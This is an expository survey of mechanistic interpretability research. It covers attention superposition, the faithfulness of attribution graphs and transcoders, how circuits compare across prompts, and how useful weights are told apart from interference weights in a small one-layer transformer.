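The phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" show why this makes the weights of a single head misleading. Suppose one head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" and raises the logit of "bay" by 1. Another attends to "keep" only from "in", raises "mind" by 1 and lowers "bay" by 1. After "keep in", the two heads together raise "mind" by 1 and leave "bay" unchanged. But someone who read only the first head's weights would conclude that the model promotes "keep in bay".

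A toy model in Anthropic's January 2024 update showed how heads might share functions more generally. The researchers invented five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with only two heads. The model stored the five features in a geometric arrangement much like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but generally only if the OV matrices were sparse.

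In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for superposition across attention heads and layers in an 18-layer language model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, using 100,000 features that could each draw on any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. An autoencoder trained on two attention layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders. The team took these results as significant evidence of superposition.

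They were less successful at explaining attention patterns. They tried to learn query and key features in matched pairs, with each feature interacting only with its partner. This would have replaced the large table of terms with a short list. In almost every version, about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and the simplest version could not reproduce the patterns accurately. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using features already extracted from the residual stream.

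In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split its query and key matrices into simple parts that can span several heads. They found one query part and one key part that interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query part had no distinguishable effect. The heads mostly seem to read different information from those tokens, so they aren't simply duplicates.

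Even so, Luger, Kamath and colleagues wrote in *HeadVis* (May 2026) that there was no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. Their standard was a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear across several. Attention to recent tokens doesn't meet that standard because it is visible in each head. The evidence so far makes it likely that heads share work, but doesn't make it likely that this sharing routinely hides functions from someone who reads the heads one by one.

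### The 2021 framework in terms of features

Olah returned to the original framework in Anthropic's July 2025 update. The framework still divides each head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit, and it still includes copying, previous-token and induction heads. But the rows and columns of each circuit's table are now features instead of tokens.

For a feature X, Olah defines two related features. Prev(X) means that X was present at the previous token, and say(X) makes the model produce something that would activate X. The heads of 2021 then have short descriptions:

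- The OV circuit of a copying head turns X into say(X).
- The OV circuit of a previous-token head turns X into prev(X).
- An induction head has the OV circuit of a copying head, and its QK circuit matches X at the query with prev(X) at the key.

An induction head may also match prev(Y) at the query with a key feature indicating that Y appeared two tokens earlier. This allows for the matches on two or three tokens that Redwood Research had found the simple account left out.

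The restatement also explains why positive eigenvalues had been a reasonable sign of copying. In a small model, token embeddings roughly serve as the simplest features X, and the unembedding vectors as the corresponding features say(X). If each X mainly promotes its own say(X), the OV table is close to diagonal, with positive entries, so its eigenvalues are positive. The same reasoning applies to the product of an induction head's QK matrix and a previous-token head's OV matrix. Researchers had used eigenvalues as a substitute for features they could not yet extract, but eigenvalues are still useful. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of W_QK tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads.

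Olah's note describes what the team expects these circuits to look like and contains no new measurements. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies a similar idea to trained models. It describes a head's computation as rules of the form "feature a … feature b", each of which makes an output feature more or less likely. These rules are skip-trigrams with features in place of tokens.

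### Attention research in 2026

Methods for tracing attention are now used outside Anthropic, but not in every kind of attribution graph. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaced attention layers with many sparse heads and used them with transcoders to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with such heads for Qwen3-1.7B, including the pairs of features that determine where each head attends. Mazur and colleagues still froze attention patterns in their June 2026 graphs of image generators and left explaining them to future work.

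In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) analyze attention heads without autoencoders. They choose a property, such as an item's category, and compare how queries relate to keys that match on this property and to keys that don't. The difference isolates the directions the head uses to compare that property. In toy models, the method recovered the correct number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for all the properties. Otherwise the properties overlapped, which is superposition within a single head. The method also found interpretable directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, but it can find only properties that a researcher has thought to test.

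Luger and colleagues studied what attention heads in Haiku do across a large body of text. One of the induction heads they found uses the induction mechanism described in 2021, but matches rhyming sounds instead of repeated tokens. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for the sound at the end of the line matches a key feature for a line break after a similar sound. Its OV circuit then copies the line break.

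Other heads were harder to describe. An early head, previously known for measuring the width of a line, also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. In QK attributions on individual examples, the head appeared to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had no explanation for this limit, which had not shown up in the individual examples.

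They also re-examined a head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the text that activated it most strongly contained such a question. To find out what else it does, they looked for features that its key weights map close to "correct answer". These features were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but they all seemed to mark content as relevant in some way. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, finding the marked content that the model is about to repeat. They had checked only a handful of examples and could not state the function precisely enough to test it.

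This head may be difficult to describe even if its function isn't spread across other heads. A transcoder feature reads along one direction and writes along another, but an attention head can compare many directions at once. Luger and colleagues suspect that some attentional functions can't be broken down into simple pairs, and researchers have little experience interpreting anything so complex.

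## 2025 and 2026: does the graph of one prompt describe the model?

An attribution graph describes a replacement model running on one prompt. Researchers mostly want to know about the original model and about prompts in general, so they have to infer from the replacement to the original and from one prompt to others. Several groups tested these inferences in 2025 and 2026.

The 2021 framework needed no replacement model. Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the model's own trained matrices, so a reader might misunderstand an entry in their tables, but the entry was certainly part of the model. The encoder and decoder vectors of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) are the weights of a second network, trained to imitate the first. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function, which would then fail on unfamiliar text.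 They hoped to limit this by training on varied text and by making the CLT reproduce the output of every MLP layer, not just the final answer. They wanted the replacement to reach its outputs by the same steps as the original, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness.

### Disturbing both models and comparing the results

Researchers can check a graph by switching off a feature in the original model and seeing whether the graph predicts the effect. Ameisen and colleagues did this for every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The rank correlation between the influence calculated from the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. They also found that a feature's influence summed over all paths predicted its effect on the output better than its direct edge to the output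 did.

A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs contain information about the original model. However, the comparison used absolute values, so a graph with suppression and support mixed up could have scored just as well. Some of the agreement between directly connected features is also automatic, as in the acronym experiments.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same small change to the residual stream of the local replacement model and of the original, with attention patterns frozen in both, and followed its effects from layer to layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalized squared error was about 0.4, as expected for two changes of equal length with that cosine (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). For the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the cosine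 ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the kind of change.

The two models then diverged further with each layer, as the direction of the effect became gradually less accurate and its size could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the size errors arise because the local replacement model does not recalculate the layer normalization denominators. Larger CLTs were slightly less faithful on these measures, even though they reconstructed the original activations better. Separate transcoders for each layer scored about the same on cosine similarity, so the problem is not specific to CLTs.

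The successful experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku were much less demanding than the tests behind these results, though the researchers acknowledged that the two seem hard to reconcile. The Haiku experiments changed whole groups of features, often by a large amount, and checked for coarse effects such as "Sacramento" replacing "Austin". In principle, a graph also predicts the effect of changing any single feature at any layer, but those predictions are unreliable more than a few layers ahead.

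### Steps that a CLT leaves out

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT merged the repeated Copenhagen features and so left out their exchange with the Denmark features. That exchange may be a real step in the original model.

Merging some repeated features makes sense. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model must keep amplifying old information to prevent it from being drowned out. A CLT can represent all of this amplification with one feature. Separate transcoders need a feature at every layer, and if one is missing, researchers can't trace the path any further back. But the same flexibility also lets a CLT skip steps that do more than amplify.

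*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports this failure in a toy model that computes a Boolean function by a known mechanism. The CLT can rewrite a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour.

For example, suppose one layer computes whether a and b differ and whether c and d differ, and the next layer checks whether both are true. Only 4 of the 16 possible inputs pass both tests. A CLT can assign an early feature to each of those four inputs and have it write the final answer directly, so no feature represents the second step.

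The sparsity penalty can favour this shortcut. It depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's decoder vectors. That length only doubles if a feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, and the penalty grows by even less if the feature is strongly active, because its tanh function levels off. Activating another feature in a later layer instead would add a new term to the penalty.

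### A toy model of unfaithfulness

A single-layer transcoder has less room to learn a different mechanism from the original, because its output has to match the original's after only one nonlinear step. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms. Many different algorithms sort a list correctly, but two that have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm. He then shows that a single-layer transcoder can still learn the wrong mechanism.

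The original model in his example calculates the absolute value of each number in a list. It can do this exactly with two neurons per number:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

One neuron handles positive values and the other negative ones. Each input number has a fixed chance of being drawn at random from between −1 and 1, and is otherwise zero. When Olah trained a transcoder on this data, it learned features that matched these neurons almost exactly.

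He then added one special input that appeared repeatedly in the transcoder's training data:

p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …).

The original model did not change and treats p like any other input. But with p making up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a new feature, which contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output, where λ and b are learned numbers. This "datapoint feature" recognizes p and produces the right answer for it. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they were no longer active on p. The transcoder had memorized an input that the original model had not.

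Suppose λ is 1, b is 2 and only the datapoint feature is active. On p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the first three outputs are (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original model outputs (0.9, 1, 1), but the datapoint feature gives 2.9 − 2 = 0.9 for all three outputs, so the second and third are wrong. Each output depends only on its own input in the original model, but on all three inputs in the transcoder. An attribution graph for p would show this false dependence even though the transcoder's outputs on p are correct.

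Handling p with one active feature instead of three lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty. In Olah's experiments, datapoint features appeared when the number of times p was repeated, multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty, was high enough. Language models do memorize some text, and a transcoder should have features for that text. But a researcher who finds such a feature can't tell from the transcoder alone whether the original model memorized the text too.

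Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output would change in response to a tiny change in each input. For the first three numbers at p, the original's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. In the example above, the datapoint feature's Jacobian has a 1 in every cell. One can therefore add a penalty to the transcoder's training for the difference between the two tables:

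‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²_F.

Calculating the full tables would take an enormous amount of compute in a large model, so he multiplied both by random vectors and compared the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. This eliminated the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers were still slightly distorted.

The remedy has its own problems. A transcoder could learn features with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian but are rarely active. Matching the original model's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If the original model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things, its Jacobian will include small effects of those other things, and a transcoder that matched it would copy this noise from superposition. Olah presented the note as preliminary, and the only evidence for the remedy comes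 from this toy problem. The two conditions for datapoint features, repeated text and a sparsity penalty, are common in training transcoders for language models.

### A known circuit in GPT-2

Real models rarely have a known mechanism to compare a graph against. GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit is a partial exception. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons in it that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, built an attribution graph for the single prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features with the strongest effects on the ten most likely answers. Goodfire then ran the prompt with every possible starting year and recorded which years each feature promoted.

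Many of the features were relevant to the task, but they didn't reproduce the neurons' tidy pattern:

- The strongest input to the answer "18" came from a feature that is active on later dates in text full of dates, including one in Roman numerals. In this task, though, it mainly promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 as an answer to 90.
- Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted years between about 10 and 30.
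- A third had an effect only when the starting year was 11.
- A fourth favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

The researchers also found a feature that promotes even years after odd ones. In ordinary text, it is active just before the second half of a contrast, such as on "and" in "pros and cons".

Goodfire concluded that CLTs can find relevant structure without the laborious experiments of the original 2023 study, but that the result was less clean. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to unfaithfulness. The 2023 study combined statistics from many prompts, whereas the CLT features came from a single prompt with 11 as the starting year, which would favour features specific to numbers near 11. The comparison also measured each feature's effect on the logits in isolation, using a method designed for neurons that write to only one layer.

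Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead contain separate lookup features for different combinations of digits. The researchers who reviewed the method on Neuronpedia in 2025 suggested that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information but not its geometry. Ameisen and colleagues saw the two accounts as complementary and noted that some of their important features, such as those for numbers beginning with 95, don't fit a trigonometric description.

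Olah distinguishes faithfulness from simplicity. Many small features could approximate a helix accurately, and the explanation would be needlessly complicated but not false. He considers unfaithfulness the more serious problem, since researchers can still learn true things from a faithful but clumsy explanation.

### From one prompt to others

Even a perfectly faithful graph describes only one run of the model. The Neuronpedia reviewers call attribution graphs "execution traces", the programming term for a record of what a program did on one input.

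One obstacle to generalizing is that features are often too specific, as with the twelve "during" prompts that had no active feature in common. Larger CLTs seemed to have even less general features. A smaller CLT might have a more general "during" feature, but it would also capture less of the computation. Broad features can also have gaps. If New York and Los Angeles have their own features, a feature for American cities may be inactive on those two. Two graphs can therefore have different features even when the model does much the same thing on both prompts.

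Ameisen and colleagues found it hard to study how well a mechanism generalizes, even with related features grouped by hand, because each prompt may activate a different subset of the mechanism's features.

### Why inactive features go unseen

By default, a graph contains only features that are active on its prompt. This makes it small enough to read, but it leaves out inactive features that can be part of the explanation. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph does not show them.

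Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives an input of 3 from other parts of the prompt and −5 from features for a familiar name. Its total input is −2, so it is inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and the −5. With an invented name, the −5 disappears and the feature becomes active. To explain why a model makes up an answer about someone it knows little about, a researcher would need to know what kept this feature off.

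Ameisen and colleagues could add an inactive feature to a graph once they suspected that it mattered, but it is hard to choose which ones to add from tens of millions. They compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin" and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. This works well if researchers already have a contrast in mind, but it makes the method somewhat less able to find mechanisms that nobody expected. The team also suggested a more automatic search for features that would become active if a single other feature were switched off. Combining data from many prompts does not solve the problem by itself, because TWERA does not count a connection that always keeps its target inactive.

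### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

If the graphs of two prompts differ, the model may have used two mechanisms, or the method may have captured different parts of one mechanism. Two studies from 2026 support different explanations, though neither tested attribution graphs built from transcoders.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits without a replacement model. Their method, ACC++, starts from an attention head that attends strongly to some token. It splits the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions and calculates how much each earlier component contributes along each direction. It then removes the largest contributions one by one until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the edges of the circuit, and the method repeats the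 process for the heads that supplied them. It doesn't explain how MLP layers produced their contributions.

They applied it to sentences such as "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", which the model should complete with "Kelly". In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups according to whether the answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

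One GPT-2 head copies the answer to the end of the sentence in both groups, but its inputs in the two groups point in partly opposite directions. When the answer is the second name, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head uses that mark. This can't work when the answer is the first name, so the head uses more general cues about parallel structure. Ge and colleagues also found a difference between the two orders in 2024.

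This is reasonable evidence for two ways of finding the name, although a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. In GPT-2, 63% of the signals passed a statistical test of whether their descriptions fitted them, compared with only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive.

By contrast, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found circuits that looked different but did the same thing. They used a copying task in which the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to produce the target. They made five versions of the task, four with words from different frequency bands, from rare to common, and one with a mixture. For each version, they extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, by removing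 connections between components whenever this barely changed the output.

Circuits for different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits for the same band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two circuits for different bands shared 36.6%. Since even repeated extractions from the same band shared less than half of their combined connections, a researcher with one circuit per band might have mistaken this variation for a difference in how the model processes rare and common words.

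The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered by adding connections found for only one band to the connections common to every band. The added connections helped the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own band, depending on the model. If some had been specialized for rare words, they should have mainly improved performance on rare words. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands also gave no sign of separate computations.

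Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly distinguished the two circuits. The team also found that a common way of evaluating circuits can hide the problem. Keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the selected connections, can make a circuit's accuracy appear up to 85 percentage points higher.

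The two studies are compatible, because changing word frequency leaves the copying task the same, while changing the order of the names changes which cues identify the answer. Franco and colleagues also examined the signals that pass between components, and Bayat Makou and colleagues left open whether specialization exists among features within a component. But Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit from one group of sentences would work on the other, so differences between the two groups' circuits may overstate the differences in mechanism.

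Listing the features two attribution graphs share is therefore a poor test of whether the model used the same mechanism on both prompts. The "during" prompts make a misleading result even more likely. A better test would be to check whether an intervention suggested by one graph has the same effect on the other prompt.

### Combining graphs

Many graphs together could give a more general account of the model than one. In 2025, the Neuronpedia reviewers listed merging graphs from several prompts as an open problem, and noted that people usually discover general algorithms by comparing many related prompts. Lindsey and colleagues had averaged the influence of features over 200 harmful prompts, which identified important features but did not produce a merged circuit.

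The 2026 studies of components summarized many circuits in other ways. Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This preserves a circuit that the method found on a prompt, but leaves out whatever is specific to the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the connections that appeared in most of the repeated extractions, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

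Both approaches are easier with components than with features, because an attention head is the same head on every prompt. A majority vote over the twelve "during" graphs could discard every feature that promotes the word, since each is active in only some of the graphs. Researchers would first have to decide which features count as the same. The Neuronpedia reviewers raised the possibility of training transcoders with broad and narrow features arranged in a hierarchy, which might let software group related features automatically.

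### Graphs as hypotheses

Ameisen and colleagues, who developed attribution graphs, say they mostly use a graph to suggest a specific mechanism, such as one feature activating another that makes a word more likely, and then test that mechanism on the original model. They do not defend the graphs as complete descriptions of a model. On this view, a graph can be useful even if many of its edges are wrong.

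The Neuronpedia reviewers make a similar case. Researchers can use probes and interventions to test a mechanism they have already thought of, but the mechanisms in language models are often hard to guess. With a graph, researchers can find possible mechanisms they would not have thought to test. The reviewers believe that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions about models.

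A small study in Anthropic's August 2025 update follows this approach. Researchers told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It said that it didn't know, although it normally answers correctly. In the graph, features for preschool-age children led to features for role-playing as a child, which strengthened "I don't know". The researchers then strengthened one of the child features on a different prompt, "How old are you?", and Haiku said that it was five years old instead of saying that it was an AI. This supports their interpretation of the feature beyond the original prompt, but it doesn't test the path to "I don't know".

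Treating graphs as hypotheses is a good answer to the objection that some of their edges are false, because experiments can expose false edges, but it is a less convincing answer to the objection that graphs leave things out. A researcher could test every arrow in the Copenhagen graph and still miss the exchange with Denmark, or test every feature in the Michael Jordan graph and never learn about the "can't answer" features.

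## 2026: measuring which weights matter in a one-layer transformer

A full table of a model's weights includes the connections that a graph of one prompt leaves out, but it also includes all the interference. In August 2026, Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic published *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an attempt to tell useful weights from interference in a trained language model. The model was small enough that they could score every weight. Until then, the team had measured the harm from interference only in toy models, where the researchers chose the correct circuit themselves.

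### A small transformer as 331 million virtual weights

The model has 2.9 million parameters, with one attention layer of four heads and one MLP layer of 1,024 neurons. Its vocabulary contains 4,096 tokens, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. It has no layer normalization, a complication that earlier weight-based analyses had to set aside. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

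They then rewrote the model as connections between input tokens, positions in the text, features and logits. Only the features had to be extracted from the model, which the researchers did by training a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP layer. They multiplied the matrices along each route through the model, as in the path expansions of 2021, to get six families of virtual weights. In the table, an "input" is either one of the 4,096 tokens or one of the 1,024 positions.

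| What each weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| An input to a logit, directly | 21.0 million |
| An input to a feature, directly | 21.0 million |
| A feature to a logit | 16.8 million |
| An attended input to a logit, through one head's OV circuit | 83.9 million |
| An attended input to a feature, through one head's OV circuit | 83.9 million |
| Two inputs, through one head's QK circuit | 104.9 million |

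The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model, because each pair of units now has its own number. In the original model, they all share the 256 entries of the stream. The rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, provided the transcoder's errors are added back at the end.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

The researchers scored each weight on its effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions for better or worse, and its helpfulness, which is how much it improves them.

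Effectiveness estimates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's predictions with the weight and without it. The formula is

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)].

Here a lists the amounts the weight adds to the logits at one position in the text. Var_p is the variance of those amounts, with each vocabulary token counted in proportion to the probability p that the model gives it, and E is the average over a large body of text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities.

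For a weight w that acts on a single logit j, the formula becomes

½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)],

where s is the activation of the source. The factor p_j (1 − p_j) is close to zero for tokens that the model considers almost impossible. Suppose that a weight of 3 leads to a token with probability 0.0001, that a weight of 1 leads to a token with probability 0.4, and that both sources have activation 1. The larger weight scores ½ × 9 × 0.0001, or about 0.00045. The smaller one scores ½ × 1 × 0.24 = 0.12, over 250 times as much.

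For a weight that acts on a feature, the researchers recalculated the feature's activation without that weight, including the effect of the threshold. A weight that keeps a feature inactive can therefore score highly, whereas ERA and TWERA give zero to any connection whose target is never active. The researchers calculated effectiveness for all 331 million weights using about 537 million tokens of text.

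Helpfulness is the measure the team had already used in its toy models, the average rise in the loss when one weight is removed. For a weight to logit j, removing it changes the loss at one position by

ln(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw))),

plus s × w if token j is the one that actually comes next.

Suppose a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token that the model gives a probability of 1%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.009 when a different token comes next, and raises it by about 1.99 when this token comes next. The weight therefore reduces the average loss if the token comes next more than about once in 230 cases.

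These losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. When the loss rises by 0.01 nats, the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 1% on average.

Helpfulness is the more direct measure, but it takes a lot of computation. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it can take an enormous amount of text to tell which effect is larger. The researchers therefore measured helpfulness only for the weights in their examples and for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens for the random samples.

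### The weight from "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter that appears in capitals in the titles of some academic papers. After "ACETYLCHOL" and "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Of the three routes to the logits, the direct route from the input scores " Mrs" highest, the attention route scores "ely" highest, and the MLP route scores "ATION" highest. But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

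The largest direct weight from the token "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Raising the logit of a token that never comes next can only increase the loss, so this weight is harmful whenever it affects the predictions. Someone reading only the weights might think the model had learned about some obscure word.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage because the other routes lower the logit for "utions" so far that the token has almost no chance of being chosen. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other tokens near the top were also plausible continuations in capitals.

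This example is strong evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models. It involves only an input token and a logit, whose meanings are known, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder. The claim that the weight is harmful is based on its measured effect on the loss, not on the researchers' sense that "INutions" looks wrong.

### Features that are easier and harder to read

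Large weights often make sense. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest positive weights connect it to the Chinese full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, which the tokenizer splits into several tokens. Its strongest negative weights connect it to Latin-script tokens such as " European" and " fran". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list.

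Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down the list. However, it doesn't fully separate useful weights from harmful ones, because some of the most harmful weights also have fairly high effectiveness.

A third feature is active on line breaks in computer code, mostly in repeated declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but it also receives information about position through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel out. The large weights are therefore misleading when they suggest that the feature responds to where a token is.

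The most effective weights into this feature are the one from the line break and strongly negative ones from other whitespace tokens, such as spaces. The researchers worked out the mechanism from these weights and some recorded activations. Attention to tokens that indicate code, such as "public" and ");", gives the feature similar amounts of input on line breaks and spaces, but the negative weights prevent it from activating on spaces.

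Sorting the weights by size would have put the least relevant ones at the top. Effectiveness alone didn't explain the feature either, so the researchers also had to compare contributions from different routes and check them on real text.

### How many weights the model needs

The researchers measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights with widely varying effectiveness to see how the two relate across the whole model. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Some moderately effective weights were helpful and others were harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each family the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

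They then removed weights from the model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that they had not used for training:

| Share of weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 nats |
| 70% | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 0.070 nats |

Guessing at random among the 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats, and the trained model has a loss of 3.38. Removing 85% of the weights therefore reverses less than 2% of the improvement from training. Choosing which weights to remove by their size worked much worse. But with 99% removed, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, the predictions were much worse.

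Even 15% of the weights is about 50 million, far too many for a person to read. To find out whether a better selection method could leave a much smaller set, the researchers estimated how many weights are helpful at all. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but the share that was clearly helpful was still in the tens of percent.

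An estimated 2.4% of the weights (about 8 million) account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% (about 45 million) account for 99%. The model has 2.9 million parameters.

The 2.4% figure is less certain than the results in the table. It comes from fewer than 200 weights in the sample, and a few rare but very important weights could change it considerably. It also adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and nobody has tested how well the model predicts with only those weights.

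### Why removing interference was not enough

The researchers concluded that identifying interference weights is necessary but not sufficient for reading a model's circuits from its weights. They had hoped that removing the interference would leave a sparse, readable model, but tens of millions of weights remained in a model with only one layer.

They suspect that the main problem is the choice of units, or basis, used to describe the model. One of their examples is the rule that a token ending a word comes before a token beginning one. Suppose 500 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. Written as connections between individual tokens, the rule takes 500,000 weights. If all of them are helpful, a method that removes only interference can't shorten the list. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", the rule would take 1,501 connections: 500 into the first unit,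 one between the two units and 1,000 out of the second.

This is a convincing explanation for at least part of the problem, but the study didn't test it or offer a new basis. The model may instead contain a great many small, separate facts about tokens that can't be summarized so neatly. The researchers suggest using their two measures to recognize a better basis if someone finds one, since most of its weights should be ineffective or harmful. Even then, a reader would have to account for how tokens compete for attention, which was also a problem for the skip-trigram tables of 2021.

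Replacing the transcoder to get better features for the MLP layer would leave about 63% of the weights unchanged, because those weights connect only tokens, positions and logits. To shorten that part of the description, researchers would also have to find useful groups of tokens or a better way to divide up the attention heads.

### What one small model can establish

One model is enough to show that interference weights occur, as the "utions" example does, but the percentages could easily be different in other models. The researchers stopped training while the loss was still falling, and a model trained for longer might have fewer harmful weights or arrange them differently. They also acknowledge that several of the transcoder's features have more than one meaning, and that the attention heads probably do too. With better features, more of the weights might turn out to be unnecessary.

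The scores also depend on the choice of text. The researchers trained the model on documents labelled as English or code, where other languages are rare, and measured both scores on the same text. A weight that is useful only in Arabic could therefore count as harmful.

Neither measure is practical to compute for every weight in a large model, so the researchers think measures that need less computation, such as ERA and TWERA, are still worth developing. In the small model, effectiveness gave results similar to those of a modified version of ERA, and they advise readers not to make much of the difference. The similarity is encouraging for the earlier work on Haiku, although the comparison did not use that work's exact formulas.

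### Scoring weights together

Removing weights one at a time can give the wrong measure of their importance when they interact, for example by underrating weights that duplicate each other. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) raised this objection to the toy-model study of July 2025 and proposed scoring all the weights together.

Their method gives each weight a score and trains these scores. Each training step chooses at random how many weights to keep, mostly switches off those with lower scores, and adjusts all the scores to reduce the loss. After many steps, the weights that are most useful in combination should have the highest scores.

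Arora and colleagues tested this on a close copy of Anthropic's toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Their method identified the important weights far better than weight size, ERA or TWERA. When they kept only the highest-scoring weights, the model could reach a lower loss than with all its weights, presumably because this removed some of the interference.

Part of this advantage is unsurprising, since they trained the scores to do well on much the same test. They also didn't compare their method with effectiveness or try it on the one-layer transformer. Still, the result is a reason to doubt Turner and colleagues' suspicion that no other way of scoring weights would leave a much sparser model. Turner and colleagues based this on judging each weight's helpfulness by removing it individually. Scoring the weights together might show that a smaller set is enough, though a reader would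 still have to interpret those weights.

### Neurons as an alternative basis

In November 2026, two groups argued for using the model's own neurons as a basis, which the field had largely abandoned. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons in language models add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both in text about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in text about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its effect is the same in both cases, although it seems to have two unrelated meanings if one considers only the text that activates it. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

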